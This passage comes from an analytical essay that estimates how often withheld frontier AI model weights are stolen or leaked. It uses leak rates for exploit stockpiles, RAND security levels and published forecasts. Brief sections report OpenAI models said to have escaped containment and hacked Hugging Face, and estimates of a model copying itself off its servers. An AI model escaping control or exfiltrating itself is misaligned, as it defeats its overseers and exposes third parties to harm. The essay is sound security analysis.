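If only half of leaks were detected, the estimate for the 11 organisations doubles from 0.026 to 0.052, and if only a quarter were detected, it rises to 0.10. If there were actually 22 holders, the estimate halves to 0.013. If there were 22 holders and only half of their leaks were detected, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would still be 0.026. Undetected leaks and uncounted holders are both likely, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

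The four known losses suggest that few losses are detected, because only the NSA seems to have discovered its own without outsiders' help. The CIA's task force warned that the agency would also fail to notice a quiet theft of "the vast majority of data on Agency mission systems" (quoted in Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*).

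Detection also varies by country. All four holders were American or Italian, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that its data over-report incidents in countries where English is widely spoken. A Russian or Chinese agency could have lost as much as the NSA without any Western researcher hearing of it.

### What no confirmed theft of frontier weights can show

A count of zero gives a rate of zero, which is obviously too optimistic, but it can still set an upper limit. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no theft in T years is exp(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT = ln 20, or about 3. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the evidence, so the limit is

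r ≤ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For frontier developers, T is the number of lab-years, where a lab-year is one developer guarding its weights for one year. OpenAI has withheld GPT-3's weights since May 2020, and DeepMind has withheld Gopher's since about the end of that year, for a total of more than 12 lab-years. Adding Anthropic and others brings the total to roughly 20. With no confirmed theft, the upper limit is 3/20, or about 0.15 thefts per lab-year.

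The figure of 0.15 thefts per developer per year is an upper limit, not an estimate, and would allow one theft every seven years at each developer. If only half of thefts come to light, the limit doubles to 0.30. There is even less evidence for models withheld specifically because they were considered dangerous. Mythos Preview had supplied only two-thirds of a year by early December 2026, which gives an upper limit of 3/0.67, or 4.5 thefts a year.

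A single estimate requires an added assumption. Counting zero thefts in 20 years as half a theft gives 0.5/20, or 0.025 a year. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary theft and two imaginary years, gives 1/22, or 0.045 a year. The first figure almost equals the stockpile rate, but only by coincidence.

### Models whose weights outsiders had

Six developers' decisions to share weights can be dated well enough for a rough separate rate.

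| Model | Shared with | Time shared | Leak of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | At least 4 institutions | Up to 0.7 years | No |
| GPT-3 | Microsoft | 6.2 years | None known |
| OPT-175B | Hundreds to thousands of researchers | At least 0.8 years | None known |
| Stable Diffusion | Just over 1,000 researchers | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | 1 week | Yes |
| Miqu | A few customers | Up to 0.3 years | Yes |

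There were 3 leaks in about 8.1 model-years, or 0.37 per model-year, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 1.1. Microsoft's custody of GPT-3 accounts for three-quarters of those model-years. Without it, the rate is about 1.6, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.6. The two rates reflect different practices, because Microsoft had a large commercial incentive to protect GPT-3, while the researchers who received LLaMA had very little.

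Even the lower figure is more than ten times the stockpile rate. Selection explains some of that gap, because a company that shared its weights with a partner without a leak would not appear in the table. But it would take about 100 such model-years without a leak to bring the rate down to the stockpile level. Most of these developers were also less worried about secrecy than a developer holding a dangerous model would be.

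### What raises or lowers the rate

A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events for each factor tested. Twenty-two leaks would therefore be enough to test two factors at most, and only with a proper sample of secrets that did not leak for comparison. The effects below are instead judgements from individual cases.

More people with access should mean more leaks, but the estimates from Grimes and from Herbig's list of spies differ on how many more, and OPT-175B did not leak despite being shared with a very large number of people. What people can access probably matters as much as how many have access. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The charge is still unproven, and a recorder could pick up methods and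 plans but not weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want tighter limits on employees' access.

Motive can outweigh both. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, prosecutors opposed the engineer's release by citing his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", but this does not show that a government sent him. There is clearly money to be made from exploits. Google, quoted by CyberScoop, said Coruna's spread suggested an active market for second-hand exploits. Nobody has publicly described such a market for stolen frontier weights, but a model that finds valuable exploits would attract the same buyers.

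Large files are harder to move unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that defenders have an advantage because model weights are large and a server running a language model should send out little except text. It also notes that users make an enormous number of requests a day, which gives a thief plenty of traffic to hide in. The paper excludes theft through a developer's laptop and theft of the hardware itself. Those exclusions matter, because Williams carried Trenchant's code away on a portable drive, and size did not protect the 400 gigabytes taken from Hacking Team.

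Other things being equal, exploits should leak faster than model weights, because an exploit has to reach a target's computer to be used and weights do not. The stockpile rate may therefore be somewhat too high for a model kept on its maker's servers, although as far as anyone knows, the four large losses did not depend on exploits being used in the field.

### When several holders decide separately

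A secret can also get out because one of its holders thinks publishing it would make the world better off. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this becomes likely as the number of holders grows, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

In their model, releasing the capability has a true value V for everyone, which is negative if release would be harmful. Each of N holders estimates V with a random error and releases if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, a single holder wrongly releases with probability

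p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one holder misjudges is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as for leaks from several holders. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, each holder has a 16% chance of misjudging. Because the most optimistic holder can release the capability alone, the chance of a release is 50% with four holders and 58% with five.

GPT-2 came close to this pattern, because several groups held back their replicas before two students published one, although it isn't clear that the students were wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example, saying that only four governments were thought to have its secret when *The Progressive* set out to print it. Five governments had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, and the magazine was an outsider that had worked out the principle itself, so this was a case of rediscovery followed by a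 unilateral decision. Their example of Joseph Rotblat fits better. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody, but he confided in colleagues when war broke out.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that holders compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In a version of the model where the true value varies as much as the errors do, a holder with one peer should release only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and a holder with three peers only if it exceeds 1. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support such conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. That is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which shows only that secrecy becomes fragile when any one of several holders can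 end it.

The assumption that the errors are independent is more doubtful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers agents who learn from what others do. A developer that sees three competitors holding back similar models has some reason to doubt its own optimism, which would make a mistaken release less likely than the formula gives. Commercial pressure makes one more likely, because the formula assumes that every holder cares only about the common good, and a developer may earn a great deal by releasing first.

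## What the rates imply for forecasts about withheld frontier models

If frontier model weights leak at the same rate as exploit stockpiles, a developer has a few per cent chance of losing a model's weights in any one year. Several people who have worked on AI security expect theft to be more likely than that. Others think the question hardly matters, because rivals will soon build models that are just as good.

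### Why some experts expect theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI developers protected their secrets no better than an ordinary start-up. He expected China to make AI the top priority of its intelligence services once it understood what was at stake. According to a security expert he cites, a private company would probably lose its model weights to such an effort even after a crash programme to protect them, and only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

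Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody has publicly shown that they did. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because such leaks rarely come to light.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022 and now directs the non-profit Palisade Research, reached a similar judgement in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He pointed to the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers obtained partly by breaking into the less secure of its many contractors. The Discord group reached Mythos in a similar way. But Ladish also called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, since solving it requires no new science. He worried mainly about cost, guessing that full protection would take about a third of an AI company's budget,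 so a company that paid for it would fall behind those that didn't.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting weights, put the insider problem as a calculation in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If 50 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98% sure of each, the chance that none of them steals the file is

0.98^50 = 0.36

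which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The result depends almost entirely on the 2%, which is an illustration and covers no particular length of time. At 0.5% per person the chance of a leak would be 22%, and at 0.1% it would be 5%. The true figure for AI developers is probably closer to the rate at Los Alamos than to Herbig's much lower average for Americans with security clearances.

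The best-known prediction of a theft comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. For the scenario, Dean (2025) assumed in *Security Forecast* that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights in 2024 and that 0.5% of staff with access to important secrets were already passing them on, a share based roughly on the Manhattan Project. The scenario follows a single course of events, so its date for the theft is little evidence of how likely a theft is.

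### How far developers can raise their security

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from recruiting insiders to tampering with suppliers' products. It also defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
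| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by capable states | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Years |

A developer that meets a security level can still lose its weights to the corresponding attacker. In Dean's version of the scale, the developer must have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. An attacker who made six independent attempts in a year would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^6).

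Ladish guessed in 2024 that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 3 by December 2026. The developers' own statements are hard to compare with these guesses because they use different scales. In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, according to Aschenbrenner. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the protections of the company's third safety level and now covers insider threats. The policy recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry, which suggests that Anthropic had not reached it.

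GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Ladish described the same incentive problem two years earlier.

RAND's urgent measures are fairly ordinary. It recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people read them, and hire outsiders to attempt a theft. RAND thought most of this was feasible within about a year. Level 5 security is much harder to achieve. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, a search of the hardware supply chain for hidden flaws, and background checks that can take years. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never pass these checks. Nevo replied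 that only the small groups working directly with the full weights would have to follow such rules.

RAND judged it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop, or until about 2029. A developer could disconnect a withheld model much sooner, since it has no public customers. But about 40 organisations were using Mythos to repair their software, and a disconnected model could not have helped them in the same way. The developer must therefore choose between protecting the weights and letting defenders use the model.

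### Why others would put the effort into defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments can't reliably keep powerful AI in a few hands, particularly as training gets cheaper. They also think such a policy is fragile because it depends on a few organisations never failing. They would rather strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

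An incident in July 2026 gave this argument some support. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face responded using a Chinese model running on its own computers. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But it is only one incident, and attackers can download the same open-weight models.

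The argument is strongest when rivals catch up quickly. If they are a year or more behind, a stolen model gives the thief capabilities that no downloadable model has. Nevo also points out that a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer has built a better one. Defenders also need time to fix the flaws a new model can exploit, so a period of secrecy can be part of the defence, as it was in Project Glasswing.

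### Published forecasts

The most direct expert forecast is a poll, cited by Dean, from an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, and they weren't asked for a probability.

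Their answer is less pessimistic than it sounds. If "most likely" means a chance above one half, and five American developers are at risk for the 5.1 years until 2030, the yearly rate for each must be at least

ln 2 ÷ (5 × 5.1) = 0.027

This is within the 0.01 to 0.03 range for known large losses from exploit stockpiles. A theft from at least one developer by 2030 can therefore be more likely than not, even though each developer has about a 3% chance of a theft each year.

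On the play-money betting site Manifold, people can bet on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that someone stole a proprietary model's weights in a cyberattack. On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 41% chance, apparently with 36 traders. For four developers over less than eight months, that is about 0.2 disclosed thefts per developer per year, above the upper limit of 0.15 suggested by the absence of any confirmed theft. The price was probably too high. Two automated traders, with estimates of 18% and about 25%, were betting against it on the grounds that a company would have to suffer a theft, notice it and then admit it.

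Fifty-seven forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack by 2023. The weights did not leak, but the question covered only one unpopular model for eight months. In September, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone will confirm before 2027 that OpenAI's weights were taken in the July 2026 incident. Because that forecast is about a single incident, it provides little evidence about theft in general.

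Two longer-term forecasts have too few participants to be useful. A Metaculus question on whether any frontier developer's weights will leak or be stolen before 2030 had six forecasters in December 2024. Manifold's question about a Russian theft before 2030 stood at 50%, apparently with three traders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of problems such as weight theft, but the reported findings include no probability of such a theft.

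### The chance that a capability stays exclusive

A withheld capability is still exclusive if nobody can use it except the developers withholding it and the people they have authorised. It can stop being exclusive because someone steals the weights, because unauthorised users get lasting access, or because an outside rival builds an equally capable model. If these are independent, the chance that it is still exclusive after t years is

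P(t) = exp(−at) × exp(−bt) × C(t)

where a is the yearly rate of weight theft, b is the yearly rate of lasting access leaks, and C(t) is the chance that no outside rival has caught up.

A theft rate of 0.05 is roughly the top of the stockpile range after doubling it to allow for undetected losses. A rate of 0.15 is about the highest that is easy to reconcile with the lack of any confirmed theft. Over nine months, or 0.75 years, they give

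1 − exp(−0.05 × 0.75) = 4%

1 − exp(−0.15 × 0.75) = 11%

The rate of lasting access leaks is closer to a guess. OpenAI ended the Sora leak within hours, and the Discord group is known to have used Mythos for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a longer lapse, in which about 50,000 people working for outside vendors could use Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. They had permission to use the models, so this is a borderline case. Counting it as one leak in about 20 lab-years gives a rate of 0.05 per lab per year, and doubling that to allow for unreported leaks gives 0.1.

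According to Epoch AI, Chinese models catch up after seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of a match rises evenly from zero at four months to one half at seven, and then evenly to certainty at 14, the chance that no rival has caught up after nine months is 36%.

| Developers | Time | No theft (a = 0.05 / 0.15) | No lasting access leak | No rival has caught up | Still exclusive |
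|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 96% / 89% | 93% | 36% | 32% / 30% |
| 1 | 3 years | 86% / 64% | 74% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 5 | 9 months | 83% / 57% | 69% | 36% | 20% / 14% |
| 5 | 3 years | 47% / 11% | 22% | About 0 | About 0 |

The rows for five developers assume that all five hold comparable models and that their leaks are independent. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the risk if the developers share contractors or adversaries.

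The time rivals take to catch up affects the result far more than anything else. Eliminating theft would raise the chance that one developer keeps a capability exclusive for nine months only from 32% to 33%, and eliminating access leaks would raise it to 34%. If rivals always took four months to catch up, the chance would be zero, and if they always took 14 months, it would be 89%.

Theft matters more when rivals are further behind. Suppose progress at the frontier has sped up so much that every lag is three times as long. No rival would then catch up within nine months. Over that period, raising the theft rate from 0.05 to 0.15 would lower the chance of exclusivity from 89% to 83% for one developer and from 57% to 39% for five. Over three years, one developer's chance of exclusivity would be 9% at the lower theft rate and 7% at the higher one.

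Mythos offers a rough check on whether lags have grown. Eight months after its announcement, no open-weight model was publicly known to match it on hacking tests. The unstretched lags give a 43% chance of that outcome, so it doesn't show that lags have grown.

The formula also treats theft and catch-up as separate, although a rival that steals training methods will catch up sooner. Some ways of losing exclusivity do more harm than others. A state that steals the weights may keep them to itself, whereas an open-weight release gives the capability to everyone, including defenders.

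### How well the older cases apply

The size of the weights should make theft rarer. Dean put a frontier model at about 8 terabytes in December 2026, while an exploit can be tiny. Copying that much over a network in two months would need about 1.5 megabytes a second, roughly the traffic of two or three high-definition video streams, and a developer that limits outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing it. Size gives less protection against an insider with a portable drive. Methods are far smaller than weights, and Dean's definition of a serious theft of methods involves only about a kilobyte of the most important information, which an employee could memorise.

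Stolen weights are closer to the exploit cases than to the nuclear ones in what a thief can do with them, though Nevo notes that running a stolen model still takes some machine-learning skill and perhaps details of its design. Chips are a bigger constraint. Russia, for example, depends on smuggled or Chinese chips, according to a Manifold question about the country. A thief in that position could run some copies of the model but might not be able to serve millions of users or train a successor. A few copies are probably enough to look for software flaws, so the chip shortage limits economic use more than hacking.

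States have stronger reasons to steal a frontier model than to steal most exploits. Dean says foreign intelligence services and other state-backed groups carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop. Chinese cyber activity rose by 150% in 2024, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited in The Cipher Brief. That figure covers all targets, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Still, the stockpile rate comes mostly from years when few governments cared about AI weights, so it is a doubtful guide to the next few years.

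AI has also made attackers more capable. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attackers working faster and hitting more targets with fewer resources, and CyberScoop summarises it as finding that state hackers no longer have a skill advantage over lone criminals. If so, RAND's budgets are out of date, because a group with $1 million may now be able to do what used to cost $10 million. Defenders have the same tools, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best protections against AI misuse. Developers can test their own systems with their strongest models before anyone else has them, which should help as long as they act on what the models find.

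No historical case resembles a model breaking out by itself. Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face incident the first significant autonomous AI hack. Dean estimated the chance that the leading company's model could copy itself out of its servers at below 1% for December 2026 and 30% for December 2027. These were guesses from early 2025 about an imagined company, but the increase shows how quickly a rate based on human thieves could become obsolete.

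State interest and better attack tools probably raise the risk more than large file sizes reduce it. For the model a major state wants most, a rate of 0.05 a year seems a more sensible starting point than 0.02, and 0.15 is plausible.

### What a delay of months is worth

A few months of secrecy can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what defenders do in that time. Microsoft released its fix for EternalBlue a month before the exploit was published. That gave users time to protect their computers by installing the fix, but WannaCry later infected computers that still didn't have it.

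An illustration with invented figures shows how the timing works. Suppose a withheld model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the maker takes three months to fix it, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix every two months. After T months, where T is at least 3, the share still exposed is

2^(−(T − 3)/2)

| Secrecy ends after | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|
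| 3 months or less | 100% |
| 4.5 months | 59% |
| 9 months | 12.5% |
| 10.5 months | 7% |

An extra six weeks of secrecy protects 41% of the computers if it comes just after the fix is ready, but only about 5% if it comes after nine months. During the first three months, before the fix is ready, it protects no computers by itself, though it shortens the remaining wait for the fix. Real updates are less regular than this assumes, and some machines never get them, so the last few per cent may stay exposed however long the secret lasts.

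The same nine months would help much less against a danger that takes years to fix. Organisations will need a long time to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and no software update protects people from a biological weapon.

Aschenbrenner makes a different case for delay. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. If he is right, a theft that removed most of a lead would do harm even if the thief never used the model in an attack. A developer that delays its own model also uses up some of that lead. Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model to strengthen its safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address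 security* (2026). Six weeks is long enough to close known gaps but far too short to reach level 5.

### What should change the estimate

A single confirmed theft would triple the point estimate of the theft rate, from 0.025 to 0.075 a year. If investigators found that someone had copied the weights two years before the theft was discovered, other developers' clean records would also be weaker evidence that no one had stolen their models.

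Another year without a known theft should change the estimate only slightly. Five developers would add five lab-years, lowering the upper limit from 0.15 to 0.12. In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, about ten participants in a security forecasting session gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a state's theft of weights within a month. Even if they are right, the government might not tell the public.

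Proof that people in China were reselling Mythos would be a reason to raise the estimated rate of access leaks, especially if the resale had lasted months. If skilled attackers failed to steal a developer's weights in an independent test, that would be a reason to lower the estimated theft rate for that developer.

The result depends mostly on the lag, so the most informative observation would be the date an open-weight model matches Mythos on hacking tests. A match in December 2026 would put the lag at about eight months, close to the past average. If no open-weight model has matched it by summer 2027, the lag will have exceeded Epoch's longest, and theft will deserve more weight in any forecast. The lag could grow that long because the frontier is moving faster, because the new limits on rented chips are working, or because other developers are also withholding equally capable models.
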